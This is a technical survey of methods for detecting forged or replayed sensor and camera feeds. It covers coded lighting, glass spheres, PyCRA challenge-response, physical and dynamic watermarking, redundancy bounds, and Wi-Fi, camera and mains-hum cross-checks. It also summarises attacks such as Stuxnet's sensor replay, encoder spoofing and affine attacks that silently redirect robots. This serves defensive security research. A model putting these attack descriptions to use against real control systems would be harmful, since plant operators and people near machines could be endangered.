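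Michael and colleagues found one kind of edit especially hard to detect even in a public recording. It changes how much light a surface reflects but leaves its shape and the timing alone. The equation for a single pixel shows why. If a forger halves the brightness of a jacket in every frame, each pixel becomes

½ × (l + c(t)) r = (l + c(t)) × (r / 2)

apart from the noise. This is what a genuine jacket that reflects half as much light would produce, so the code image looks normal. Such edits can't add a person or remove a sentence. They might still change some of the writing on a sign, which can matter a great deal. Michael and colleagues mention a video from the 2020 US election in which someone altered a sign to make it look as if Joe Biden had greeted the wrong crowd.

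### Glass spheres as extra views of the scene

*Totems* (Ma, Chai and colleagues, 2022) proposed an earlier way to protect pictures without electronics, which is to place four glass spheres between the camera and the scene. Each sphere bends light and shows a small, distorted view of the scene from a slightly different position, so each photograph contains five views. A forger who removes a person from the main picture also has to remove them correctly from every sphere.

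To check a photograph, the verifier marks the outline of each sphere by hand. Software estimates the sphere's position from its known size, then calculates the path of the light through the glass for every pixel inside the outline. It uses these paths to build a 3D model of the scene from only what is visible in the spheres. It then renders the model from the camera's position and compares the result with the photograph, one small patch at a time. Building the model took about five hours on one graphics card, so the method was far too slow for a live feed.

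Ma and colleagues tested 37 photographs, 30 of which they had altered. They measured average precision, which is high when the patches a detector ranks as most suspicious are the altered ones. Over all the patches, the spheres gave an average precision of 0.71, while random guessing would have given 0.095. They compared the method with two learned detectors on each kind of edit. On photographs where software had removed a person, the spheres scored 0.67 and the better of the two detectors scored 0.18. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the researchers had to shrink the photographs to run that detector, and resizing can reduce its accuracy.

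In theory, the forger can't alter the views in the spheres consistently without knowing the exact properties of the glass. These properties were not very secret in the tests, because Ma and colleagues used spheres that anyone can buy online and took the properties from the manufacturer. They suggest more complicated shapes for real use. Even with ordinary spheres, they detected a forgery in which they had moved a person to a matching position in the main picture and every sphere. The forgery looked right to a human viewer, but its geometry was inconsistent.

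The glass spheres have to remain in the picture near the subject, where they block part of the view. If someone crops them out, the verifier can no longer check the photograph. The spheres also reliably reveal only large changes, such as a missing person, and not small ones, such as a different facial expression. Noise-coded lamps can stay out of the picture and, unlike the spheres, also show when a camera recorded a video. However, the spheres work on a single photograph, while a code in the lighting needs several seconds of video. Neither method reliably detects a change of colour. If a forger recolours a jacket in both the main picture and the spheres, the 3D model will contain the new colour too and will match the main picture.

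## Probing with the sensor's own signal or the robot's own movement

A camera records light from other sources, so to challenge it a verifier has to put a screen, lamp or other object in the room. Active sensors, such as radars, ultrasonic rangefinders and many joint encoders, emit a signal and measure what returns, so a verifier can challenge them by changing that signal at random. A verifier can also challenge a robot by having its motors add small random movements, which should show up in the robot's measurements. Both methods work even when a sensor reports only a single number, such as a joint angle.

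### A sensor that falls silent at random

An attacker can feed a sensor false signals without touching it. For example, a magnetic encoder measures the speed of a toothed metal ring by sensing how its teeth disturb a magnetic field, and an attacker with a coil nearby can overpower that field. The sensor measures the false field correctly, so a chip that signs data at the sensor would sign the wrong speed. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated attack that made one rear wheel sensor report too low a speed while a car braked on ice. The anti-lock brakes had kept the car under control until the attack, but it then skidded off the road.

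Their defence, PyCRA, which they first published in 2015, relies on the fact that the ring is passive: it disturbs a magnetic field but does not produce one. If the sensor stops emitting, the returning signal should stop too, and anything that still arrives must come from an attacker. PyCRA therefore multiplies the sensor's normal signal A(t) by a random switch u(t), which is 0 during a challenge and 1 the rest of the time:

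B(t) = u(t) × A(t)

Each silence lasts only milliseconds, so it hardly disturbs normal operation. The sensor doesn't need to share a secret, because it both issues the challenge and checks the response.

An attacker who knows about PyCRA will try to stop transmitting as soon as the sensor does. But the field of the attacker's coil takes time to fade, and the attacker can't switch off early without knowing when the next silence will begin. PyCRA looks for the remaining signal as it fades. It assumes that the attacker cannot reach the sensor, its wires or its software, and cannot replace the ring.

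The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, which could hide the attacker's. In one example, the attacker's signal disappeared two milliseconds into the silence, while the sensor's took about 15 times as long. PyCRA uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict the fading signal ŷ(t), subtracts it from the measured signal y(t), and averages the square of the difference over T measurements:

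g = (1/T) Σ (y(t) − ŷ(t))²

Suppose the model predicts 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 volts. Genuine measurements of 0.81, 0.59 and 0.45 give g ≈ 0.00007. If an attacker's fading signal raises them to 1.10, 0.75 and 0.50, g is about 0.038, more than 500 times as high. The alarm sounds when g passes a threshold based on the sensor's ordinary noise. A poor model requires a higher threshold, which lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected. Temperature and ageing change how a sensor behaves, so the model needs regular recalibration.

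### A weak signal after the silence

The attacker also has to decide when to resume transmitting, because transmitting during the silence would reveal the attack. Shoukry and colleagues make this decision harder with what they call a confusion phase. After a silence of random length, the sensor restarts at a reduced strength of A/β and returns to full strength only after another random delay. Noise partly hides the weak signal, so the attacker needs longer to be sure it is there. While the attacker waits, the sensor collects clean measurements.

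As with the coded lamps, a signal at half strength takes four times as long to detect with the same confidence. In general, an attacker who weakens the signal by a factor of β multiplies the detection time by β².

An attacker can react faster only by accepting more mistakes. If the chance of starting too early is α in each challenge, the chance that PyCRA exposes the attacker within K challenges is at least

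1 − (1 − α)<sup>K</sup>

With α at 1%, the total risk reaches 63% after 100 challenges. To keep it at 1% over those 100 challenges, the attacker would have to reduce α to about 0.01% and wait longer each time. PyCRA can issue many challenges in a short time, so even a patient attacker has to keep α very low.

### Tests on a wheel sensor and a card reader

Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on the toothed ring of a Mazda RX-7, which they turned with an electric motor. The ring produced a 71-hertz signal, and an attacking coil swept from 60 to just over 400 hertz. They ran more than 30 experiments with attackers of different speeds. When the sensor took 10,000 samples per second, PyCRA could reliably detect an attack if the attacker's signal took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples per second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. According to the researchers, commercially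 available coils with enough power for the attack take far longer than 200 microseconds to stop.

This margin will shrink as attackers get better hardware. Other researchers have since attacked PyCRA with equipment that samples faster than the sensor. Shoukry and colleagues accept that faster equipment will lower detection rates, but argue that no attacker can react with zero delay.

PyCRA can sometimes also recover the true speed during an attack. The ring and the attacker's coil usually produce signals at different frequencies. During a silence, the signal at the ring's frequency fades as the model predicts, while the attacker's does not, so the sensor can discard the false frequency and keep the true one. In more than 90 experiments, recovery usually required the attacker to lag by 10 to 15 milliseconds, much longer than the lag needed for detection alone. The sensor could therefore detect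 a fast-reacting attacker but fail to recover the wheel's true speed.

The last test was whether PyCRA could detect someone eavesdropping on a reader for electronic access cards. An eavesdropper's antenna emits nothing, but it draws a little energy from the reader's field, which changes how the field fades. In more than an hour of measurements, PyCRA detected the eavesdropper whenever the antenna was close enough to pick up the card's signal.

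### Random beams, random chirps and sensor noise

A radar can't detect anything while it is silent, which is a drawback in a moving car. Kapoor, Vora and Kang (2018), in *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar*, use a spatial version of the challenge that relies on the radar's ability to form several narrow beams. The radar picks a beam at random for each transmission. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) explains that the radar rejects reflections that match no beam it has sent. An attacker at the roadside doesn't know which beam comes next, and the radar can keep measuring throughout.

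A car radar can also vary its chirps, the short frequency sweeps it transmits. *Who is in Control?* (2020) describes a radar that randomly changes the starting phase or starting frequency of each chirp. A classifier then looks for responses that differ from genuine ones. It detected spoofing with 98.9% accuracy in tests that included 3,000 spoofed signals.

An attacker who alters the radar's own signal and sends it back is harder to detect, because the returned signal stops whenever the radar stops and contains any random changes the radar makes to its chirps.

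Some sensors can be identified without a challenge. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) found that tiny manufacturing flaws give each sensor a characteristic noise pattern, as they do in a camera's image sensor. They tested 44 sensors, 21 of them in a water treatment and distribution facility, and identified individual sensors with 90% to 97% accuracy. The method needs no new hardware and can reveal that someone has replaced a sensor or swapped two.

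Like other passive methods, however, it is weak against replayed recordings, which contain the right noise. A strong attacker could also learn the noise pattern and add it to false measurements. Ahmed and colleagues therefore added a challenge based on the noise to counter such attackers.

### Small secret movements

The Stuxnet malware carried out the best-known replay of sensor data while it made centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant spin so fast that they tore themselves apart. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values before each attack and repeated them in a loop to hide the attack from the alarm software and the staff. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares such an attack to intruders who record and replay security video.

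In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, now called a physical watermark, to the commands that a controller sends to a machine. For example, a controller holding a robot's elbow at 42 degrees might also tell it to move 0.2 degrees up, then 0.1 down, then 0.3 up. These movements appear in a genuine feed but not in a recording from last week. An attacker who doesn't know the random signal can't tell which old measurements would match it.

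The controller knows the watermark, so it can take its effect into account when it predicts the next measurement. For a simple machine with one sensor and one motor, the prediction follows the rule

p<sub>k+1</sub> = a p<sub>k</sub> + c y<sub>k</sub> + e<sub>k</sub>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the predicted measurement, y<sub>k</sub> is the reported one, and e<sub>k</sub> is the watermark, a random number with mean zero and variance q. The constants a and c depend on the machine and the controller, and a determines how much of the current prediction carries over to the next. When nobody is attacking, the difference between y<sub>k</sub> and p<sub>k</sub>, called the residual, is ordinary noise with variance P, so if the controller squares the residual and divides by P, the result averages 1.

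Now suppose an attacker replays old measurements y′<sub>k</sub>. When the attacker recorded them, the controller's predictions p′<sub>k</sub> followed the same rule with an old watermark e′<sub>k</sub>. Subtracting the old rule from the current one removes the measurements, because they are the same in both. The gap between the two predictions, d<sub>k</sub> = p<sub>k</sub> − p′<sub>k</sub>, then follows

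d<sub>k+1</sub> = a d<sub>k</sub> + e<sub>k</sub> − e′<sub>k</sub>

If there is no watermark, the gap is multiplied by a at every step. With a = 0.5, it falls to about a thousandth of its original size in ten steps, and the replay soon fits the controller's predictions as well as live data would. This is why an ordinary detector can miss a replay altogether. (If a is greater than 1 or less than −1, the gap grows and reveals the replay even without a watermark.)

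If there is a watermark, each step adds a new random difference with variance 2q. The variance D of the gap settles where D = a²D + 2q, so

D = 2q / (1 − a²) = 2U, with U = q / (1 − a²)

The residual during the replay is y′<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub> = (y′<sub>k</sub> − p′<sub>k</sub>) − d<sub>k</sub>. The part in brackets is the old residual, with variance P, and it is independent of the gap. The variances therefore add up to P + 2U, and the mean of the normalised squared residual rises from 1 to

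1 + 2U/P

With a = 0.5, q = 1 and P = 2, U is 1.33 and the mean is about 2.33. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, gives the general formula for a machine with m sensors as m + 2 tr(C<sup>T</sup>P<sup>−1</sup>CU), where C, P and U are matrices and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This reduces to the formula above with one sensor and B = C = 1, where B describes how strongly commands affect the machine.

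A single measurement is weak evidence, even though the mean more than doubles. With normally distributed noise and a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate, one replayed measurement would trigger the alarm only about 9% of the time. The detector therefore adds up the values over many measurements. Over 50 measurements, the total for a genuine feed averages 50 and exceeds 76 only 1% of the time, while the total for a replay averages about 117.

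### The cost of a watermark

The watermark makes the machine move slightly less well than it could. Control engineers often measure performance with a single cost that combines deviations from the target and the effort of the motors. In the simple machine, the watermark raises this cost by

ΔJ = (V + S) q

where V is the penalty for large commands and S reflects the later cost of pushing the machine off target now. Both ΔJ and U are proportional to q. Doubling the watermark's variance from 1 to 2 would raise the mean during a replay from 2.33 to 3.67, but would also double the loss of performance.

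In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) look for the watermark that gives the best detection for a given loss of control performance, and test their results in simulations. Liu and colleagues report that, for a machine with several motors, an optimal watermark can put all its randomness into one combination of commands. The best combination affects the sensors most for a given loss of performance.

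A designer can also avoid disturbing the machine's movement by altering each measurement at the sensor in a secret way and reversing the change at the controller. However, the sensor then needs extra equipment, as it does for signing.

### What dynamic watermarking proves

A compromised sensor could send many kinds of false data besides old recordings. Satchidanandan and Kumar show in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* that a secret watermark can limit all of them. They call this method dynamic watermarking. The component that drives the motor adds the watermark and must not be compromised, but the sensor may report anything.

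*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025), which applies the method to cars in a camera's view, describes it for a simple machine:

y<sub>k+1</sub> = f y<sub>k</sub> + b (u<sub>k</sub> + e<sub>k</sub>) + w<sub>k</sub>

Here y<sub>k</sub> is the true position, u<sub>k</sub> the ordinary command, e<sub>k</sub> the watermark with variance q, and w<sub>k</sub> a random disturbance with variance W, such as vibration. The constants f and b describe the machine. The sensor reports z<sub>k</sub>, which should equal y<sub>k</sub>. The verifier calculates the part of each report that the commands don't explain:

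r<sub>k</sub> = z<sub>k+1</sub> − f z<sub>k</sub> − b (u<sub>k</sub> + e<sub>k</sub>)

If the sensor's readings haven't been tampered with, r<sub>k</sub> equals the disturbance w<sub>k</sub>. The verifier can therefore test whether the average of r² is W and whether the average of r × e is zero.

To see why these tests are enough, write r as w + s, where s is the distortion that the false reports introduce. An attacker who controls the sensor can see how the machine really moves and can work out the sum be + w, but can't separate the watermark from the disturbance. The proof then takes three steps:

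1. If the average of r × e is zero, the average of s × e must be zero too, because the disturbance is unrelated to the watermark.
2. The attacker's best estimate of w is a fixed fraction of the sum be + w, namely W / (b²q + W). The average of s × w must therefore equal that fraction of the average of s × (be + w), which is again the average of s × w. Since the fraction is less than 1, the average can only be zero.
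3. The average of r² is W plus the average of s² plus twice the average of s × w. If it equals W, the average of s² must be zero.

An attacker who passes both tests forever therefore cannot add lasting distortion. Without a watermark, the fraction in the second step would be 1 and the proof would fail. The attacker could then reverse the sign of every disturbance (s = −2w) and still pass.

The guarantee applies to averages over an unlimited time, so it does not rule out a short burst of false data. It also requires an accurate model of the machine. If f or b is wrong, an untampered sensor may fail the tests, and loosening them to compensate makes false data harder to detect.

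### Tests on a motor and a simulated robot arm

Machines change speed and load, so a watermark of fixed strength may be too weak at some times and stronger than necessary at others. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a program that adjusts the strength during operation. They use "dynamic watermarking" to mean this adjustment. The program keeps the watermark weak in normal operation and can strengthen it when the detector's output suggests tampering.

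They compared several versions of the program on an emulator of a Siemens machine tool controller. The table shows the energy of the watermark and the loss of control performance relative to the balanced version. Belief is the detector's estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that an attack is under way.

| What the training rewarded | Watermark energy | Loss of performance | Average delay, in samples | Average belief during an attack |
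|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy only | 0.07 | 0.06 | 34 | 0.108 |
| Energy, performance and detection | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.858 |
| Detection only | 132 | 99 | 0 | 0.985 |

When the reward counted only detection, the watermark cut the delay by about one sample but used more than 100 times the energy. Such a watermark might still make sense for a machine that could injure someone within a single sample, but probably not for a drilling machine that runs all day.

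Aftabi and colleagues also tested the balanced approach on a real stepper motor of the kind used in 3D printers. The attacker replayed old positions and reversed the commands to the motor. The detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples. The result is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulation, but a single motor is much easier to model than a whole robot.

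A robot that relies on a camera is harder to check because the controller has to predict how a small movement will change an image. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to reduce each image to 64 numbers. A second network predicts those numbers four frames ahead from the robot's commands, including the watermark. If the camera feed is a replay, the predicted and received numbers diverge.

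They tested this on a simulated industrial arm that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. With the secret movements added as a watermark, the system detected 29 of 30 replays after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it had already raised a false alarm before the replay started. Without the watermark, it detected none. The system also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, which is too many for a robot in daily use.

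In a separate test, the system stopped the robot when the detector's confidence in an attack stayed high. The robot came within three centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs without this stop, and in none with it. In two runs, however, the system stopped the robot before the attack had begun. The stop relied on the robot's own position and speed measurements, which the researchers assumed the attacker could not alter.

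A verifier may be able to detect a secret movement without the robot's own measurements. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) hid a signal in a real robot's motion and detected it with outside cameras, although the aim was to identify the robot's control program, not to detect tampering.

### Attackers who control both commands and reports

Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot observe the watermark. An attacker who can read the complete commands and has a good model of the machine can defeat this protection by feeding the commands into a simulation and reporting the simulated positions. Those positions will show the right response to every secret movement, even if the real machine is doing something else.

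*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, by Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, re-examines Mo and Sinopoli's method against such capable attackers. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of this work, the method fails against attackers who combine computer access with knowledge of the physical system. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues proposed using several watermarks to make the system harder to learn. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, points out that purely passive detection can also fail against attackers who have a model of the system and access to the data channels. A watermark therefore still helps, as long as part of it stays secret.

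Some attackers don't need a full simulation. If they control both the commands to a robot and the positions it reports, they can change the two consistently. *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* (Ueda and Blevins, 2024) tested this on a six-jointed industrial arm made by FANUC. The arm followed scaled, mirrored or skewed versions of its intended path, but the errors that reached the controller were similar to those in normal operation.

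*Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (2024) extends the result to mobile robots. In tests, a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 3, took a completely different path while the controller's data showed it on course. The attacker needed to know the general form of the robot's equations of motion, but not details such as its wheel size, according to Troha (2026), in *Georgia Tech Researchers Expose Hidden Cybersecurity Risk in Mobile Robots*.

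A watermark added by the distant controller would not expose these changes. The attacker would alter it along with the other commands on the way out, then undo the change in the reported positions. A watermark added at the motor, beyond the attacker's reach, should be more effective. If the attacker mirrors the reported positions, for example, the watermark's effect will appear in the wrong direction. But the distant verifier also has to know the watermark, so the robot and the verifier need a shared secret that the attacker cannot read.

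The Georgia Tech researchers propose a different defence, in which the robot also reports a value calculated from its position and movement. They chose the calculation so that a reported position altered in a simple way would not match this value. Troha notes that an attacker who observes the robot for long enough could learn the calculation, so the robot's owner would have to change it often.

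## Comparing the feed with copies and with other sensors

An attacker can change a robot's commands and its reported positions so that the two agree, but a ceiling camera will still show the arm in the wrong place. A verifier can compare the robot's reports with the camera feed without sending a challenge or sharing a secret. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to forge both feeds and make them match.

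The second source can be a copy of the same feed or a different sensor that observes the same scene. Copies are easy to compare because they should be identical. Different sensors are harder to compare, but they can expose attacks whose effects would appear in every copy.

### Where the copies branch off

Suppose the camera outside the vault sends its video to the control room and also to a recorder in another building. Each site computes a hash of every frame, and a mismatch shows that one copy has changed. Comparing the hashes takes little computing power and causes few false alarms, as long as neither site recompresses the video before hashing it.

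Both copies contain everything that happened to the data before they separated, so the branching point determines what a comparison can reveal.

| The second copy branches off | The comparison can expose | Both copies repeat |
|---|---|---|
| In the control room | Later changes to stored footage | False video from the camera or the cable |
| Where the cable leaves the camera | Video that an attacker replaces further along the cable | A loop that the camera's own software produces |
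| Between the image sensor and the camera's processor | A loop that the camera's own software produces | False data from a replaced image sensor |

Van Albert and Banks cut into the cable, so a copy from the camera's side of the cut would have differed from the looped footage. Heffner controlled the camera itself, so every copy of its output would have shown the same frozen picture. In *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge*, Nagothu, Chen and colleagues (2019) also ran their test replay on a compromised camera, so an ordinary second recording would not have exposed it.

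Connecting more screens to the controller that Stuxnet had compromised would not have revealed the tampering, because they would all have shown the same looped readings. A speed gauge with its own wire to the control room could have contradicted those readings.

The copies also have to travel separately after they branch, because an attacker at a shared network switch can change both. A designer can also put a detector at each end of the path. UW CoMotion's *Using Supplemental Encrypted Signals to Mitigate Man-in-the-Middle Attacks on Teleoperated Systems* describes a pair of these detectors for remotely operated robots, with encrypted signals mixed into both the commands and the feedback.

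### How many channels have to be honest

Suppose the robot's elbow is at 90 degrees, but an attacker makes the encoder report 42. If an overhead camera measures 90, the mismatch shows the verifier that something is wrong. One untampered channel is enough to reveal tampering, however many others the attacker controls, because the attacker can't change its value to match theirs. This works as long as the false value differs from the true one by more than the normal measurement error.

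The verifier still doesn't know which channel to believe. A majority vote can settle this only if the honest channels outnumber the false ones. If up to f channels may be false, the verifier needs at least f + 1 honest ones, or 2f + 1 in total. A total of three channels is enough to outvote one false channel, and five is enough to outvote two. With four channels, two false ones that both report 42 degrees would tie with the two honest ones.

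A vote works only if every channel measures the same thing. Many robots instead combine sensors for position, speed and force, and the verifier has to work out the machine's state from all of them. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, describe such a machine with two equations:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t)

Here x is the state (for example, the angle and speed of the elbow), u is the command, and y is the list of sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe the machine and its sensors. The attack a(t) can add any value to the readings of up to s sensors, always chosen from the same set of s.

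The machine is observable if the verifier can calculate its full state from a series of readings. Shoukry and Tabuada proved that the verifier can always recover the true state despite s attacked sensors if and only if the machine stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

The number is 2s because the verifier has to rule out every false explanation of the readings:

1. Suppose two different states, x and x′, could both explain the same readings. The first explanation requires attacks on one group of at most s sensors, and the second requires attacks on another such group.
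2. Together, the two groups contain at most 2s sensors. All the other sensors must be honest under both explanations, so they can't distinguish x from x′.
3. If the machine is observable from those other sensors alone, they can distinguish any two states. The two explanations therefore can't both fit.

The converse also holds. If removing a group of 2s sensors makes two states indistinguishable, an attacker who controls half of that group can make one state look like the other.

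Three sensors are therefore not always enough to tolerate one attack. Suppose the elbow has two angle sensors and one speed sensor, and an attacker adds a constant 48 degrees to one angle reading. The two angle sensors now disagree, but the speed sensor is consistent with both because a constant error doesn't change the speed. Removing both angle sensors would leave only the speed sensor, which can't be used to determine the angle, so the condition fails. With a third angle sensor, at least one angle sensor would remain after any two sensors were removed, and the verifier could recover the true state.

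Just detecting an attack is easier because, by the same reasoning, the machine only has to stay observable after any s sensors are removed. The two angle sensors and the speed sensor meet this condition for one attack, so the verifier detects the disagreement but can't resolve it.

*On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that this problem is equivalent to correcting errors in a coded message. Correcting q wrong symbols requires any two valid messages to differ in at least 2q + 1 places. Otherwise, an altered message could be equally close to two valid ones. Extra sensors provide redundancy, as extra symbols do in a coded message.

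Shoukry and Tabuada point out that redundant sensors can't be used to recover the state if the attacker controls half of them or more. Their condition can also take a long time to check. With 30 sensors and up to five attacks, a designer may have to consider about 30 million groups of ten. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the same condition for exact recovery, but only when there is no noise. In a real machine, an attacker can hide an error no larger than the ordinary noise.

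### Comparing video with Wi-Fi

Many rooms with a surveillance camera also have Wi-Fi, and people moving through the room disturb the signal. A receiver can measure this disturbance as channel state information, which describes how each of many narrow frequency bands in the signal changes between transmitter and receiver.

SurFi, the system by Lakshmanan and colleagues, compares a movement in the Wi-Fi signal with the video in four steps:

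1. It looks for the start of a movement in the Wi-Fi signal alone, because the video may be false.
2. It determines when the movement starts and ends in the Wi-Fi signal, and how often it repeats.
3. Software finds 25 points on each body in the video and takes the same three measurements from the point that moves most.
4. SurFi gives one point if the start times are within 2.5 seconds of each other, one if the end times are within 2 seconds, and one if the frequencies are within 0.25 hertz.

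It then averages the scores of several movements and raises an alarm if the average is too low. In tests, the average was between 2.5 and 2.8 for genuine video and about 0.8 when the video showed a different activity.

The tests took place in one office measuring 4.9 by 2.6 metres. Four people each waved an arm, thumped a table and clapped, repeating each activity 21 times. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, SurFi caught only 36% of looped feeds after one movement. Lakshmanan and colleagues needed five movements to reach the 98.8% they report. Each movement lasted 10 to 30 seconds, so five would take about a minute and a half even without pauses, and a thief may have left by then.

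These conditions made detection easier than it would be in practice. The participants waved at 0.6 hertz, thumped at 1 hertz and clapped at 1.6 hertz, which are all further apart than SurFi's tolerance of 0.25. The researchers also created the sequences of five by joining separate recordings at random. The 14,112 false pairs for each activity came from only 252 recordings in total, so the sample is much smaller than it seems.

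Movement outside the room can also mislead the system. A receiver 0.9 metres from the corridor picked up people on the other side of the wall, while receivers at 3.6 and 5 metres did not. In a small shop beside a busy street, it may be hard to place the receiver far enough from passers-by.

Secure-Pose, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information*, is much faster. One neural network learns to estimate the positions of people's joints from the Wi-Fi signal. Its training examples come from software that finds the same joints in genuine video, so nobody has to label them by hand. A second network compares these estimates with the joints in the video and gives a verdict for every 12 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video.

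Huang and colleagues tested Secure-Pose in two offices and a corridor, with up to four people who could walk, wave, sit or stand still. They replaced some video segments with older ones and erased people from others.

| Kind of forgery | Forgeries caught | Genuine segments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old footage in place of live footage | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| People erased from live footage | 99.1% | 2.6% |
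| Both together | 99.2% | 1.8% |

Secure-Pose can also show the guard roughly where a person missing from the video is. It located 78.4% of the joints of erased or added people to within a quarter of the diagonal of a box drawn around the person. This was easier with fewer people in the room, because each body disturbs the signal.

The researchers trained and tested the networks separately for each place, so the results don't show how well Secure-Pose would work in a new room without retraining, or after someone has moved the furniture. The overall false alarm rate of 1.8% is probably based on roughly ten false alarms, because the researchers recorded only about half an hour in each place and tested on 30% of the recordings.

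### What a 1.8% false alarm rate means in a control room

If a verifier ran Secure-Pose on a camera every three seconds, it would make 28,800 checks a day. At a false alarm rate of 1.8%, about 518 of them would be false alarms, or about one every three minutes. At Secure-Pose's own interval of 1.6 seconds, there would be about 972 false alarms a day.

With a check every three seconds, a one-minute loop would add about 20 correct alarms, less than 4% of the day's alarms. This problem doesn't show up in the laboratory results because half of the test segments were forgeries, while almost all segments from a real camera are genuine.

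The verifier could wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 518 a day to about one every six days, and Secure-Pose would still catch about 98% of loops in the first nine seconds. False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though. If the network misjudges a person sitting in an unusual position, it will probably do so again three seconds later. An installer would need weeks of normal use to measure how often three false alarms occur in a row.

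### Comparing a robot's joint readings with a camera

A laboratory at the University of South Carolina has a real version of the overhead camera from the start of this section. In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) filmed a six-jointed industrial arm there as it repeatedly assembled and took apart a model rocket, then compared the joint angles visible in the video with those the joint encoders reported.

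Software first separates the arm from the background and produces a black-and-white outline. A simple formula, which the researchers fit to ten normal work cycles, converts each outline into six joint angles. The estimates are typically wrong by 2.8 degrees, which seems far too much to detect a small deviation. But the arm repeats the same movements in every cycle, so the formula makes almost the same errors each time. The detector learns the usual error at each moment and looks for a departure from it:

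g = (r − m)<sup>T</sup> S<sup>−1</sup> (r − m)

Here r is the list of differences between the reported and estimated angles, m is the list of usual differences at that point in the cycle, and S describes how much the differences normally vary and how they are related across joints. With six joints and a false alarm rate of 0.5% per frame, the alarm threshold is about 18.5.

For a single joint, g is (r − m) divided by the typical variation, then squared. Suppose the encoder reports 42 degrees and the camera's estimate is 44.5, a difference of −2.5. If the usual difference at this moment is −2.3 and typically varies by 0.1, g is (−0.2 / 0.1)² = 4, below the single-joint threshold of about 7.9. Now suppose the elbow is actually at 42.5 degrees while the encoder replays 42. The camera's estimate rises to 45, the difference becomes −3, and g rises to 49. The detector can detect half a degree of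 movement even though the camera's estimate is wrong by more than two degrees.

In the tests, the verifier received old encoder readings while the gripper moved 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres too low. At every distance, the full method raised earlier and more frequent alarms than the other three versions tested. Even at 0.2 centimetres, which people could hardly see, the alarms began almost immediately. That is surprisingly early for an attack that changed the gripper's final position, so part of the signal may come from small timing differences between the old readings and the live video. Replaying old readings during an otherwise normal cycle would have helped to separate the two effects.

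The results come from one robot and one task, with three repetitions of each attack. The system needs recalibration if the camera moves. If the robot does something different each time, the system has no usual error to learn, so a much larger deviation could go unnoticed.

The false alarm rate is also too high for continuous use. At 30 frames per second, 0.5% of frames is 12,960 false alarms a day. Aftabi and colleagues suggest combining evidence from successive frames in a cumulative sum to detect attacks sooner, but they did not do this. It could also filter out isolated false alarms. Their comparison is a good way to check a machine that does the same job all day, but the alarm rule needs more work.

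### Mains hum in sound and video

The electricity grid also leaves a trace in audio and video that a verifier can check. Mains electricity nominally alternates at 50 hertz in much of the world and at 60 in North America, but the frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change. The drift is almost identical across a connected grid. Microphones pick up the mains frequency as a hum from electrical equipment. Lamps flicker at twice that frequency, and some cameras record the flicker as faint bands.

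The drift works like a random challenge that nobody has to send. A recording from yesterday contains yesterday's drift, so it should not match a measurement taken today from a wall socket. Nagothu and colleagues compare the two with a correlation coefficient:

ρ = Σ (p − p̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ (p − p̄)² × Σ (h − h̄)²)

Here p is the frequency measured at the socket, h is the frequency of the hum in the recording, and p̄ and h̄ are their averages. Suppose five measurements at the socket differ from 60 hertz by +10, −10, 0, +20 and −20 thousandths of a hertz. If the hum differs by +11, −9, +1, +18 and −21, the correlation is about 0.996. If the hum comes from an old recording and differs by −10, +5, +20, −15 and 0, the correlation is about −0.52.

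Real measurements are noisier, and Nagothu and colleagues needed 25 to 30 seconds of sound for a stable result. A ten-second window reacted faster but often flagged genuine sound. They set the alarm threshold at 0.8 and repeated the check every five seconds. The method detected replays on a small test computer and a cheap commercial camera, but the researchers did not report overall error rates. A loop of only a few seconds would probably change too little of the window to trigger an alarm.

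Many recordings have no usable hum. In *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, Wyton and Rehman (2026) extracted a usable trace from only 38% of the sound recordings they tested, up from an earlier 10%. Their check of a claimed time reached an AUC of 1.0 on usable recordings and 0.774 over all 40 recordings. For usable recordings, it could also find an unknown time to within about a second in a 24-hour record of the grid. A missing trace is not a sign of forgery, because a good microphone system may remove the hum and an outdoor camera may not film any lamps.

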